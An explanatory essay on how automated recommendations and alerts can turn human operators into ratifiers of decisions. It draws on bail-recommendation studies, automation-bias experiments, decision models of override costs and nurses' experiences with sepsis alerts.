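# How AI recommendations and alerts reduce human operators to approving decisions

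## What does it mean for an operator to ratify a decision?

Many jobs now consist partly of responding to alerts and recommendations from automated systems. A ward nurse gets a warning that a patient may be developing sepsis, and a caseworker opens a benefits file with a suggested ruling at the top. Researchers who study automation call these people *operators*. Operators usually keep the formal right to decide, but without the time and information to use it, they can end up just approving whatever the system proposes. This is called *ratification*. It is hard to detect because it can leave the same record as a considered decision.

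In a hypothetical case, a train has lost power short of a junction, and the rail controller on duty has six permitted ways of dealing with the train behind it, such as holding it at the last station, diverting it or turning it back. Her screen shows all six, and the software has highlighted "hold". She has eight seconds before the second train departs, and she clicks "hold".

Her rulebook allows six options. An operator's *decision space* is the set of options she can take and realistically considers, and in those eight seconds it contains one or two of the six. *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI* (Niehaus, Hartwig and colleagues, 2022) summarises Ulich's related theory from occupational psychology, which separates objective job autonomy (the choices actually available) from subjective job autonomy (the choices a worker perceives). Neither term quite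 describes the controller's decision space, because she will list all six options if asked after the shift, but she didn't weigh them all in the moment.

Workplace rules, like time limits, can narrow an operator's choices. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) compares two workplaces that use identical software. In one, staff can question the system's recommendations, and a manager decides whether to adopt them. In the other, the same recommendations become default assignments that employees must justify overriding.

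A *recommendation* is a specific proposed action, such as the highlighted "hold." An *alert* is an automated signal that something needs attention, such as the nurse's sepsis warning, and employers often require a specific response to it. An *override* is a decision that departs from either one, as when the controller diverts the train or the nurse examines the patient and decides against the sepsis protocol.

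### A counterfactual test

An operator ratifies a decision when, given the same proposal from the system, the outcome would have been the same even if she had judged the case differently. Suppose a controller clicks the option her software has highlighted, which is to hold a train in the station. If the train would have stayed there even if she had thought it better to divert it, she ratified the software's choice. If it would have been diverted, her click was a decision, even though it matched the highlighted option.

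An operator who agrees with a recommendation is therefore not necessarily ratifying it. A controller who glances at the track diagram, sees that the diversion is blocked and clicks "hold" has used her judgement, and on another day that judgement would have led her to reject the recommendation. She may approve 99 per cent of recommendations because the software is very good, and a colleague who stopped checking the diagram months ago may have the same approval rate.

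*Automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated cue instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself, would explain the colleague's behaviour, but not that of every operator who ratifies. Another controller may see that diverting the train is better and still click "hold", because each time she overrides the recommendation she has to write a justification and take a call from her manager. Her judgement has no effect on what happens to the train, even though she isn't biased.

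The answer also depends on how different the imagined judgement is. Almost any operator would refuse to hold a train in a burning station, but far fewer would act on a mild preference for the diversion. Asking how strongly an operator would have to disagree before the outcome changed probably makes more sense than sorting operators into deciders and ratifiers.

A signature settles none of this. It proves that a person performed the act of approving, and the act is the same whether or not a different judgement would have led anywhere. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, made the point about industrial plants, where a classic method of keeping operators attentive was to have them fill in a log: people can copy down readings without taking them in. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) sets conditions for approval to count as substantive. The approver must be able to inspect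 the evidence and any objections, request further checks, and genuinely override or escalate. Eight seconds leave no room for inspecting or checking anything, so the controller falls short however conscientious she is. (Someone who has all these powers may of course never use them.)

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, put a number on something close to the counterfactual test. They define the human's unique share in an outcome as the uncertainty that remains about her action once one knows the system's output, divided by the uncertainty there was to begin with:

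$$\mathrm{Resp}(X) = \frac{H(X \mid Y)}{H(X)}$$

Here $X$ is the operator's action, $Y$ is the system's classification of the case, and $H$ is Shannon entropy, the standard measure of unpredictability. The score is 0 when the classification fully determines the action and 1 when the two are independent. If an alarm sounds in half of all cases and an operator acts whenever it sounds and only then, she scores 0. Even a few overrides raise the score considerably. If she departs from this pattern in one case in a hundred, split evenly between ignoring the alarm and acting without it, she scores about 0.08, and at one in ten about 0.47.

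The score doesn't measure how carefully an operator works. An operator who tosses a coin scores 1, while one who examines every case carefully and always ends up agreeing with the system scores 0, because her work adds nothing to the system's output. The score can therefore show that an operator contributed little of her own, but not whether she examined the cases or simply ratified the output.

Douer and Meyer also ran two laboratory experiments in which people classified items with the help of systems of varying quality. The model's predictions correlated strongly with people's actual and perceived contributions. The only systematic bias appeared among people who were poor at the task and had a much better system to help them. They relied on it too little and contributed more than was optimal, which means that a small human share is sometimes appropriate.

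### From a list of options to a single proposal

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out a ten-level scale on which the human's role shrinks step by step. At level 1 the human gets no help. At level 2 the computer offers the full set of alternatives, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out that suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. From level 7 the computer acts first, and the levels differ in how much it informs the human, until at level 10 it ignores the human altogether.

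A workplace can move from level 2 to level 5 without taking any right away from the operator, who can still refuse. But at level 2 she can see the alternatives, while at level 5 she has to think of them herself and then find a reason to prefer one. The rail controller's screen is formally a level 2 display because it lists every option, but the highlighting and the clock make it work much like level 5.

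The same model separates four functions that a designer can automate to different degrees: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Niehaus and colleagues analysed a large survey of German workers and found that, in a substantial part of the automation, technology made the decision and a person carried it out. The systems in the survey included production machines that give workers instructions, and most were not AI in the current sense. Bainbridge had already argued that an operator who merely converts the computer's instruction into a movement is a transducer, and that the computer could just as well drive a more reliable one.

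### In the loop and on the loop

People use the phrases "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" loosely. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines them by the person's causal role. A *human in the loop* is someone without whose contribution the process cannot produce its output. A *human on the loop* can step in to stop a process that runs by default, change it or override its result. The paper compares the first to a gate and the second to a switch. A controller is a gate if the train stays under its old orders until she clicks, and a switch if the software issues the hold order after eight seconds unless she objects. Baum and Laux argue that these roles differ in kind, even though the two screens might look almost the same and the roles are adjacent on the ten-level scale, at 5 and 6.

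A controller can be in the loop and still only ratify decisions. She is in the loop because no order goes out until she clicks, but she is ratifying if the same order would go out even if she changed her mind about the case. Baum and Laux accept that a mandatory sign-off is still a gate however routine it has become, and that a person who rubber-stamps at it is not an overseer. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), whose co-authors include Baum, write in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* that a gate people pass as a matter of routine "supplies no oversight at all".

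On this account, an overseer is someone systematically prepared and positioned to consciously monitor the AI and intervene when necessary, so as to substantially reduce its risks. This makes oversight a demanding way of being on the loop, which has consequences for laws such as the EU's AI Act. A person who watches attentively but never intervenes can meet the definition, because she would have corrected a bad output if there had been one.

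The strict separation between gate and overseer is partly a matter of definition. A clerk at the gate who reads every file and rejects the bad ones reduces risk as surely as a supervisor who can stop the process. Baum and Laux treat such a clerk as one person in two roles, and warn that someone who must act for the process to run has less critical distance from it.

They also raise a fundamental difficulty for the counterfactual test, which assumes that the operator has a judgement of her own to vary. A judge who reads a risk score beside the case file could in principle reach a view without the score. But in their example of a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care, long use has made her sense of what a dangerous patient looks like depend on the system's predictions, even when she overrides an alert. It is therefore unclear what would have happened had her own judgement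 differed. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes a milder form of this dependence, in which the operator remains responsible for the final decision while the system redistributes attention and confidence. An override is thus good evidence that someone did not ratify that particular decision, but weaker evidence that she judged independently.

### The monitor's impossible task

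The worry is older than modern AI. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about process plants and flight decks, where designers tended to see human operators as unreliable and automated whatever they could. Operators were left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody had worked out how to automate, including checking that the automation was working.

Bainbridge gave two reasons why people are bad at monitoring automated systems. First, experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. The second, more fundamental reason is that no operator can check in real time that a computer is following its rules, because a computer can make any fully specified decision faster than a person, using more dimensions and more exact criteria. The operator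 can only judge at some higher level whether the computer's decisions look "acceptable". Bainbridge called this an impossible task. The computer was given the job because human judgement was not adequate to it, so the operator has no clear basis for accepting or rejecting the result.

The argument is strongest where its premise holds and the decision is fully specified. But a caseworker may know something about a family that the system has no field for, and on that point her judgement is not just a worse version of the computer's. Bainbridge concluded that where a person has to follow the details, the computer should decide by methods and at a pace that the person can follow, even if that is technically less efficient.

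### Control and the feeling of control

*Perceived autonomy* is how far people feel they make their own decisions, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. It can differ from the control they actually have. Faas and colleagues spent three months with eight tutors on a university statistics course, who reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 students and wrote feedback on its behaviour. The tutors experienced this work as mostly autonomous, by which the researchers mean control over how and when to do a task. They remained unsure whether their feedback mattered, and the project used it to update the assistant only once. Eight tutors are too few to measure anything, but their experience shows that someone can feel free in doing a task and have little influence on its result. The reverse also happens, as when an operator has a working veto but doesn't believe anyone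 would honour it.

*Decision latitude* is the control a job gives people over what they do and how they do it, including how they use their skills. A nurse who chooses which patient to see first has more of it than one whose software orders the queue. In Karasek's model of work stress, which Niehaus and colleagues recount, a job is stressful when it combines high demands with low latitude. *Psychological strain* is the harmful response to this stress, such as the exhaustion of a dispatcher who answers alarms all night and has no say in how to handle them.

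*Self-efficacy* is a person's belief that she can perform a given task well, such as landing an aircraft if the autopilot fails. Bainbridge tied it to practice. Skilled operators know that they can take over. Without that knowledge, the job is "very boring but very responsible", and operators have no chance to acquire the abilities that the responsibility requires. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift to stop operators from switching the process to manual.

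Those operators had lost control of the plant, but not of their lives. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, call what is at stake in such cases *domain-specific autonomy*, the capacity for self-governed action within a particular area of skill. It consists of skilled competence (the ability to make informed judgements in the domain) and the capacity to form values there that are genuinely one's own.

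Competence includes knowing when to stop trusting a tool. A radiologist can see when a patient fails to hold their breath during an MRI scan, and knows the image will be inaccurate. Most AI systems give no comparable sign when they are about to fail, so an operator with a hundred recommendations to review can't easily tell which ones need her judgement. An operator's values can change even less noticeably. A caseworker who has used fraud scores for years might come to care more about fraud than about need, without ever deciding to.

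Buijsman and colleagues don't count every such loss as a harm. A programmer who can no longer write certain code unaided, but produces better code with an assistant, has given up autonomy in that task but may have more autonomy in pursuing larger goals. They worry much more about people losing control over their decisions and values.

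## How do recommendations narrow an operator's choices?

The simplest way to narrow an operator's choices is to leave options off her screen. If the rail controller's software showed only "hold" and a box marked "other", she would have to remember the other five permitted actions and enter one by hand. An interface can also leave out information she needs to tell cases apart. In Kentucky between 2011 and 2013, judges set bail in a few minutes over the phone, after a court officer described the case. A checklist gave each defendant between 0 and 24 points for the risk of a missed court date or a new arrest, but the officer told the judge only "low", "moderate" or "high". Defendants with 6 and 13 points were both "moderate", so the judge could not see the difference in their scores.

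### A suggestion becomes the default

Kentucky's courts also provide unusually good evidence of what happens when operators who already have a prediction are given a recommendation too. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied a state law that took effect in June 2011. The checklist stayed the same, but the law now recommended "lenient bail" (release without a money payment) for every defendant at low or moderate risk. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason, and a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. High-risk defendants got no recommendation, so Albright could use them as a comparison group in a sample of about 131,000 cases.

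Lenient decisions rose by about 50 per cent among low- and moderate-risk defendants. This overstates the recommendation's effect, because the same law also required judges to consider the risk levels, which had been optional. Albright estimated that judges had already used the levels in about 80 per cent of cases. After correcting for the remaining cases, she put the effect of the recommendation itself at 30 to 40 per cent for cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points among people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, for whom a "low" rating gave judges no new information.

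Judges could now give one of the two answers without explaining it. (An alert tied to a treatment protocol works similarly, with the required response as the default.) The legislature had chosen lenient bail as that answer, although judges had not usually granted it. Before the law, 32 per cent of defendants got lenient bail, while the new recommendation covered 90 per cent. To match existing practice, the legislature would have had to recommend leniency for scores below 4 points, not below 14. The recommendation therefore reflected a policy of releasing more people as well as a prediction.

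Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation shares the blame for a bad outcome with whoever wrote it. Her results fit this and are hard to explain if recommendations only inform judges about risk. But some judges may have complied because they thought the legislature wanted them to, and we can't separate that motive from fear of blame using her data.

### Less looking and less effort

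A recommendation also changes where an operator looks. She starts from a proposed answer and may stop looking once she finds enough to support it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes an experiment by Lyell and colleagues in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated system. In simple scenarios, students given wrong advice acted on an incorrect cue 65.8 per cent more often than students given no advice, partly because they looked at less of the information that could have exposed the mistake.

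*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) cites two studies in which people followed a recommendation more closely if they saw it before making a provisional judgement. Together, these findings are good evidence that people check less, but weaker evidence that they look selectively for support, since someone who checks less information will miss contrary evidence without trying to avoid it.

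Checking less can also be a rational response to a better system, even when it leads to worse decisions. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models an operator who can either accept the system's answer or spend effort checking it. In a simplified version, a right decision is worth 1 to her and the effort of checking takes away 0.2. Checking always reveals the right answer, so it leaves her with 0.8. If the system is right 75 per cent of the time, she is better off checking, and all her decisions are right. If it improves to 85 per cent, she is better off accepting its answers, and her accuracy falls from 100 to 85 per cent.

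Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, hired through an online freelance platform at their usual hourly rates. Each reviewed 44 résumés for a software job and chose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. He built the résumés from an OECD survey that had tested people's mathematics, so every decision had a right answer, and accurate recruiters earned a bonus of up to $20. He randomly assigned recruiters to receive perfect recommendations, recommendations from a "good" AI that was right about 85 per cent of the time or a "bad" one that was right about 75 per cent of the time, or no recommendations. He told recruiters how accurate their system was and gave them feedback on the first 12 résumés, which were practice. The results below cover the other 32 résumés for the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check, and adjust for differences between recruiters.

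| | Followed the AI | Seconds per résumé | Right decisions | Confidence-weighted score (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20.2 | 72.3% | 7.08 |
| Bad AI | 53% | 30.2 | 75.4% | 7.37 |
| Good AI | 74% | 18.8 | 74.4% | 7.16 |
| Perfect AI | 85% | 18.8 | 84.8% | 7.84 |

Recruiters with the bad AI followed it less often and spent about ten seconds longer on each résumé than those with the good one. They also made slightly more correct decisions, but the gap of one percentage point could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.5). The difference was borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls) on a measure that combines each decision with how confident the recruiter felt about it. Dell'Acqua reports that he registered both measures in advance.

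Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the main result would replicate. He points out that the instructions differed in wording as well as in the accuracy figure. They described the good AI as having performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the bad one as having performed "well" and made "some". Any of these words might have caused the effect. He also notes that the good AI would have scored 85 per cent on its own, about ten points more than the recruiters who used it.

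The result for time is much stronger, but it doesn't quite show that good AI made recruiters less attentive. Recruiters with the good AI spent about as long on each résumé as those with no AI, while those with the bad AI slowed down. The theory also assumes that checking improves decisions, yet recruiters working alone were right only 72 per cent of the time. The HBS AI Institute still presents the experiment as foundational research. The experiment is fairly good evidence that operators adjust their effort to the quality they expect from a system, but poor evidence that better AI leads to worse decisions.

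### Time and blame

Some operators would like to check the AI's recommendations but don't have the time. Under a throughput target, every minute spent on one case leaves less time for the others. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) found that many recruiters felt compelled to use generative AI because they needed to get through more work, managers called for it and applicants were using it. The recruiters reported only marginal gains in efficiency and a large loss of their own skills.

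Time pressure may affect the size of errors more than their number. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample with and without AI. When short of time, the experts replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one from the AI about as often as when they had more time, but these changes reduced their accuracy much more.

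An operator's psychology hardly matters when there is no time to check a recommendation. Jovchevski and colleagues give the example of Lavender, a system that produced lists of potential targets for the Israeli military in Gaza and whose users reportedly spent only a few seconds on some approvals. They argue that if the analysts using it could not have verified the targets in that time, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use of the system, not automation bias.

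An operator also has to think about what will happen to her if she is wrong. In a study from Brown University, more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in hypothetical lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a chest abnormality. Mock jurors were less likely to find the radiologist liable if she had agreed with the AI than if she had disagreed, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Michael Bernstein, the study's lead author, told Medicine@Brown (2025) that missing something the AI had found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

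Participants judged the radiologist less harshly when they knew how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, this information cut the share who sided with the patient from half to a third, Brown University reported in *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In a follow-up study covered in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75 per cent of mock jurors blamed a radiologist who had read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, but only 53 per cent blamed one who had read it twice. A radiologist who wants to disagree safely therefore needs extra time, which a throughput target takes away. These cases were imaginary, but an operator's behaviour depends on the blame she expects, whether or not a court would agree.

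Judges seem to respond to such expectations. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that just before a vote, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behavior returned to normal soon after the vote, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed. In a Canadian survey that Jovchevski and colleagues cite, many judges and lawyers did not find risk-assessment tools particularly reliable, but preferred to use them because this reduced the personal and professional risks of their decisions.

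Operators are often blamed for only one kind of mistake. Everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases someone against advice and that person commits a crime, but nobody finds out if she jails someone who would have stayed out of trouble. McLaughlin and Spiess make the same point about doctors, who risk a lawsuit if they skip a recommended test but at most a complaint from an insurer if they order an unnecessary one. Overriding a cautious recommendation is therefore usually riskier for the operator than overriding a bold one.

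### What it costs to disagree

McLaughlin and Spiess model this with what they call *recommendation-dependent preferences*. In standard models, advice affects a decision only by changing what the operator believes. In theirs, if she departs from the recommendation and turns out to be wrong, she also bears a penalty on top of the ordinary loss from the error.

A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose that any error costs the operator $L$, and an error made against the recommendation costs $L + \lambda$. She believes that the recommendation is wrong with probability $p$. Following it then costs her $pL$ on average. Overriding it is a mistake only if the recommendation was right, so that costs $(1-p)(L+\lambda)$ on average. She overrides only if

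$$(1-p)(L+\lambda) < pL, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad p > \frac{L+\lambda}{2L+\lambda}$$

With $L = 1$ and $\lambda = 0$, the threshold is 1/2, and the operator does whatever she thinks is more likely to be right. The threshold rises to 2/3 at $\lambda = 1$ and to 4/5 at $\lambda = 3$, where an operator who is 75 per cent sure that the recommendation is wrong will still follow it. By her own estimate, she is exposing a patient or defendant to a 75 per cent chance of error when overriding the recommendation would reduce it to 25 per cent. Whenever her confidence that the recommendation is wrong falls below the threshold, she approves it, and her disagreement doesn't change the outcome.

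People tend to feel losses more keenly than gains of the same size. McLaughlin and Spiess show that if the operator treats the recommended action as her reference point, this has the same effect as an extra penalty from a court or an employer. If losses weigh twice as much as gains, the threshold is again 2/3.

In the full model, a higher extra penalty makes operators follow recommendations more often and makes the decisions worse, because they draw less on what only the operator knows. An operator who is certain of the answer isn't affected, since she doesn't expect to make a mistake. The distortion is greatest in hard cases, which are often the cases where an organisation most wants a second judgement. In some settings, giving any recommendation leads to worse decisions than giving none, so McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that systems withhold their advice when they are unsure.

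These results assume that the operator and the system's designer agree on how bad each kind of error is. If a judge cares too little about jailing people needlessly, pressure to follow lenient recommendations could improve her decisions.

McLaughlin and Spiess also consider an operator who incurs a fixed penalty $d$ for every override, right or wrong, such as the rail controller who has to answer to her manager each time. In the simplified example, her threshold becomes $(L+d)/(2L)$. Once $d$ is as large as $L$, the threshold reaches 1, and she has nothing to gain from overriding even when she is certain that the recommendation is wrong. Doctors face a similar penalty when they prescribe outside the recommendations of NarxCare, an American system that scores patients' risk of drug misuse. Jovchevski and colleagues report that the system may flag them as "overprescribers", which can damage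 their reputation and even lose them their licence.

By the same logic, a recommendation should have little effect on an operator who learns nothing from it and loses nothing by ignoring it. A researcher writing for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute interviewed 23 criminal judges and other legal officials in one US state and found that judges routinely ignored a tool for predicting reoffending, which they called "useless" and "a waste of time". Some didn't know that their court was supposed to be using it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) mentions a large trial in which employment caseworkers largely ignored suggestions about which programme would suit each jobseeker. A recommendation does little to narrow an operator's choices unless the operator trusts it or someone makes it hard to refuse.

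### Trusting the system over oneself

An operator who trusts a system may follow it even if she has no fear of blame. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish between *weak automation bias*, where she follows a cue without checking easily available evidence against it, and *strong automation bias*, where she has seen that evidence and follows the cue anyway. Weak bias resembles negligence, while strong bias involves *epistemic deference*, which means treating another's judgement as more credible than one's own simply because of its source.

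In the main example, a radiologist's system classifies a lung nodule as benign. She sees that the nodule has irregular, spiky edges and that the patient has smoked heavily, and she knows both are established warning signs. She judges that the nodule is probably not benign but discharges the patient without follow-up because she thinks the system is more likely to be right.

The objection to this is that anyone making a decision that could lead to a patient's death should be able to justify it to the patient with reasons that bear on the case, such as the nodule's edges and the patient's smoking. The radiologist can only say that the system is generally reliable, and she has let that replace everything she knew about the nodule. Hospitals keep a person in the process so that someone will consider whether the system is wrong, and she hasn't done so. Even if the nodule is benign and the patient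 comes to no harm, her own reasons had no influence on the decision. Jovchevski and colleagues would allow her to follow the system after critical reflection, and they propose "reflection machines" that prompt operators to reflect in this way.

One reply is that a system's reliability is itself evidence about the patient. If the system has been right in 95 of 100 similar cases, and the radiologist in 80, she has a good reason to trust it over her own reading. People who insist on their own judgement often do worse. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found that 90 per cent of the bail judges in the study underperformed the algorithm when they overrode it.

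Jovchevski and colleagues agree that deferring can be rational, especially when a system far outperforms people at something they cannot verify in a reasonable time. But they deny that an operator's lack of confidence is enough to justify it. They imagine a loan officer who thinks an applicant with an irregular income will repay, but isn't very confident. The system rates the applicant as high-risk. The officer knows that its training data contained too few gig workers, but defers to it because it has usually been right. His trust is misplaced, even though he was unsure of his own judgment, because he had a specific reason to doubt the system in this case.

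In an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, participants decided whether to cooperate with another player after seeing that player's record. Among those who had judged the other player very unlikely to cooperate, 6 per cent cooperated without advice, and 44 per cent cooperated when advice labelled as AI-generated encouraged them to. The same advice labelled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect. Since the label alone made the difference, these participants were probably not responding to the AI's track record.

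In the pathology experiment, the experts dropped their own assessment for a conflicting one from the AI in 67 of 560 AI-assisted estimates. This made 38 estimates worse and 29 better. Jovchevski and colleagues count only the 38 as automation bias, but their argument about reasons applies just as much to the other 29, because the experts gave up their own view in the same way.

Whether an operator should defer to the system depends largely on whether the operator knows something that the system doesn't. The loan officer did, and he should have acted on it. If the system has a better record than the operator and nothing suggests that the case is an exception, trusting the system seems reasonable, and a radiologist could comfortably explain that to her patient. But her approval is then not an independent check on the system, and a hospital that counts it as one overestimates its protection against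 the system's errors.

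## How do automated alerts become orders?

Many American hospitals use software from the company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, explain that the current version gives each patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The score alone doesn't require staff to do anything. The hospital has to choose a threshold, such as 25, above which the software shows an alert. It also has to write a protocol that tells staff how to respond, for example by drawing blood or giving fluids, and decide how freely they may depart from it. By the time a nurse sees the alert, other people have made most of these decisions without seeing the patient.

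Northern Light Health's *Possible Adult Sepsis Alerts* (2025), an instruction sheet for ward nurses, covers the last steps from alert to order. The hospital group's alert uses fixed rules instead of a learned score, and appears when a patient's chart contains at least one sign of organ dysfunction and two signs of inflammation throughout the body. The nurse must then notify the provider (the doctor or other clinician in charge), get directions and record the contact. The sheet doesn't give her the option of examining the patient and deciding not to call. Her judgement can still affect what she tells the provider, who decides what happens next. The exceptions also reflect some judgement. For example, the software gives no sepsis advice for patients on a palliative care plan, and withholds it for 48 hours after a provider orders a standard plan for heart surgery.

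### A nurse refuses

In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, describes what happened when he objected at the last of these steps. A few years ago he was helping in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. While he was listening to the ambulance report, the hospital's system flagged her for sepsis. The charge nurse, who was running the shift, followed the protocol and told him to get her into a room immediately, take her vital signs and start intravenous fluids.

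When Hart examined the woman, he saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were not working properly, so he warned that the usual large volume of fluid might build up in her lungs. The charge nurse cited the alert and repeated the instruction, but Hart refused. A physician overheard the argument and ordered dopamine, a drug that raised the patient's blood pressure without adding fluid. Hart believes this averted a complication that could have killed her. The hospital wouldn't comment on the case, but a spokesperson said that AI "supports, not supersedes" the judgement of its staff.

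The alert may have been correct. The article doesn't say whether the woman had sepsis, and her catheter was a reason to doubt that fluids were safe for her, not that she had sepsis. If the alert was correct, a more accurate model would have led to the same instruction. The problem arose after the alert, when the charge nurse treated "possible sepsis" as enough reason to give this patient fluids.

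Hart could refuse to give the fluids, but he needed a physician to order something else. One happened to overhear. Otherwise, he would have had to find a physician himself while a colleague with authority over the shift was telling him to give the fluids.

### Recommended or required?

Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, followed a sepsis alert that she was sure was wrong. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* retells the account she gave The Wall Street Journal in 2023. She was sure that the algorithm had not taken the patient's leukaemia into account. But she understood the hospital's rules to require the protocol unless a physician approved an exception, and she said she could face discipline if she overrode the alert and turned out to be wrong. She drew the patient's blood, and the test was negative. The blood draw exposed him to a risk of infection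 and could add to his bill.

UC Davis described its rules differently. It said that protocols such as drawing blood after a sepsis alert were recommended but not required, and that nurses didn't face discipline for overriding an algorithm unless they did something "blatantly against standards of care". It also said that a nurse who felt strongly that the protocol made no sense for her patient should use her clinical judgement and contact the physician.

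Both accounts could be accurate. In both, a nurse who disagrees with the alert has to call a physician, while a nurse who agrees can draw the blood. Beebe also had to guess what a manager would later consider "blatant". An option that a hospital permits on paper isn't really available to a nurse who believes she could lose her job for using it. By her own account, Beebe ratified the alert, because her disagreement with it didn't change what happened.

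One negative test doesn't show that the alert was unreasonable, since a blood test does little harm and can catch a deadly infection early. *Risky Business* (Hwang, 2024), published in the magazine of Beebe's union, reports her broader complaint that the system often flags patients who are very unlikely to have sepsis and misses those she is already treating as emergencies. "I've sent people to ICU and that thing never went off," she said.

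Beebe's unit later tried a device with the opposite problem, because nurses couldn't tell what to do about its alerts. The BioButton is a small sensor worn on the chest that continuously tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing. Its manufacturer, BioIntelliSense (2023), announced the launch at UC Davis as a "transformational" programme for patients in the bone marrow transplant and cancer services. Beebe, who was also a union representative, asked managers for a formal discussion before the rollout. Nurses wanted to know how the device would work on different body types and how quickly they would have to respond to alerts, and she says managers had few clear answers.

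Managers said that the BioButton could help with the early detection of haemorrhagic strokes, a particular danger on Beebe's ward. She objected that changes in heart rate, temperature and breathing come late in such a stroke. Earlier signs include slurred speech, poor balance and difficulty waking the patient, and the device measured none of them. Its alerts showed that vital signs had changed but gave no specifics, and when she followed them up, she often found nothing.

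UC Davis stopped using the BioButton after about a year. According to Beebe, the hospital found that nurses noticed trouble much faster than the device did in the very sick patients its alerts were supposed to help. The hospital told Scientific American that it had piloted the device alongside existing monitors and decided not to adopt it because the alerts offered no clear advantage over them. The hospital's account is milder than Beebe's, but both suggest that the alerts did not improve on what the hospital already had. The hospital could make this comparison because it kept its existing monitors during the pilot.

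### How many nurses can override?

National Nurses United, the largest union of registered nurses in the United States, surveyed its members about AI between January and March 2024 and received more than 2,300 responses. The union was already campaigning for a pause on AI in health care, and members with bad experiences may have been more likely to reply. Several of the survey's percentages also cover only some of the respondents.

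| Who the percentage describes | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | Don't trust their employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI | 60% |
| All respondents | Their employer uses algorithms to rate how ill patients are and predict the nursing hours they need | About 50% |
| Nurses whose employer uses such ratings | Their own assessments don't match the computer's | 69% |
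| Nurses whose employer automates the handover report between shifts | The reports don't match their own assessment | 48% |
| Nurses in facilities that use devices to capture images and sound, for example to score pain or assess wounds | Can't change the software's assessment | 29% |
| Nurses in facilities that use scores to predict outcomes, complications or readiness for discharge | Can't change the score to reflect their judgement | 40% |

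The union doesn't say how many nurses were in the last two groups. An article in American Nurse says that most nurses working where AI heavily directs care can't override the algorithm, but both of the survey's figures on changing an assessment are below half.

A nurse who can't change a score may still be free to act against it, so these answers don't show how many nurses must follow an algorithm. An earlier survey by the same union came closer to measuring this. Becker's Hospital Review reports that 24 per cent of 1,042 nurses said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interests. Of those nurses, 17 per cent could override the algorithm, 34 per cent needed permission from a physician or supervisor, and 31 per cent weren't allowed to override it. So about 16 per cent of the whole sample had been prompted to make such choices and couldn't override the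 algorithm on their own authority.

More recent surveys deal mainly with trust. In the 2026 survey behind *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust*, 22 per cent of nurses trusted AI tools to support safe care and 39 per cent were unsure. Only 19 per cent thought nurses had a real say in choosing and introducing the tools. McKinsey's *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI*, based on the consultancy's 2026 survey, reports that the vast majority of American nurses believe AI could improve patient care, but it also identifies trust as the main barrier.

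Employers can change who has the final say without changing the software. At Keck Medicine of USC in California, nurses objected to a new system that rated how much care each patient needed. Hwang reports that they were preparing to picket when management issued a memo stating that only a registered nurse could make the final decision about hours of care. The software kept producing ratings, but nurses had written authority to reject them.

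### Why most alerts are false

Beebe's experience of frequent false alarms is what one should expect from an alert for a rare condition, even a fairly good one. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 patients have sepsis. An alert catches 80 per cent of them, which is 16 patients. It also fires wrongly for 10 per cent of the other 980, which is 98 patients. A nurse who responds to all 114 alerts will find sepsis in 16 cases, or 14 per cent:

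$$P(\text{sepsis} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{16}{16 + 98} \approx 0.14$$

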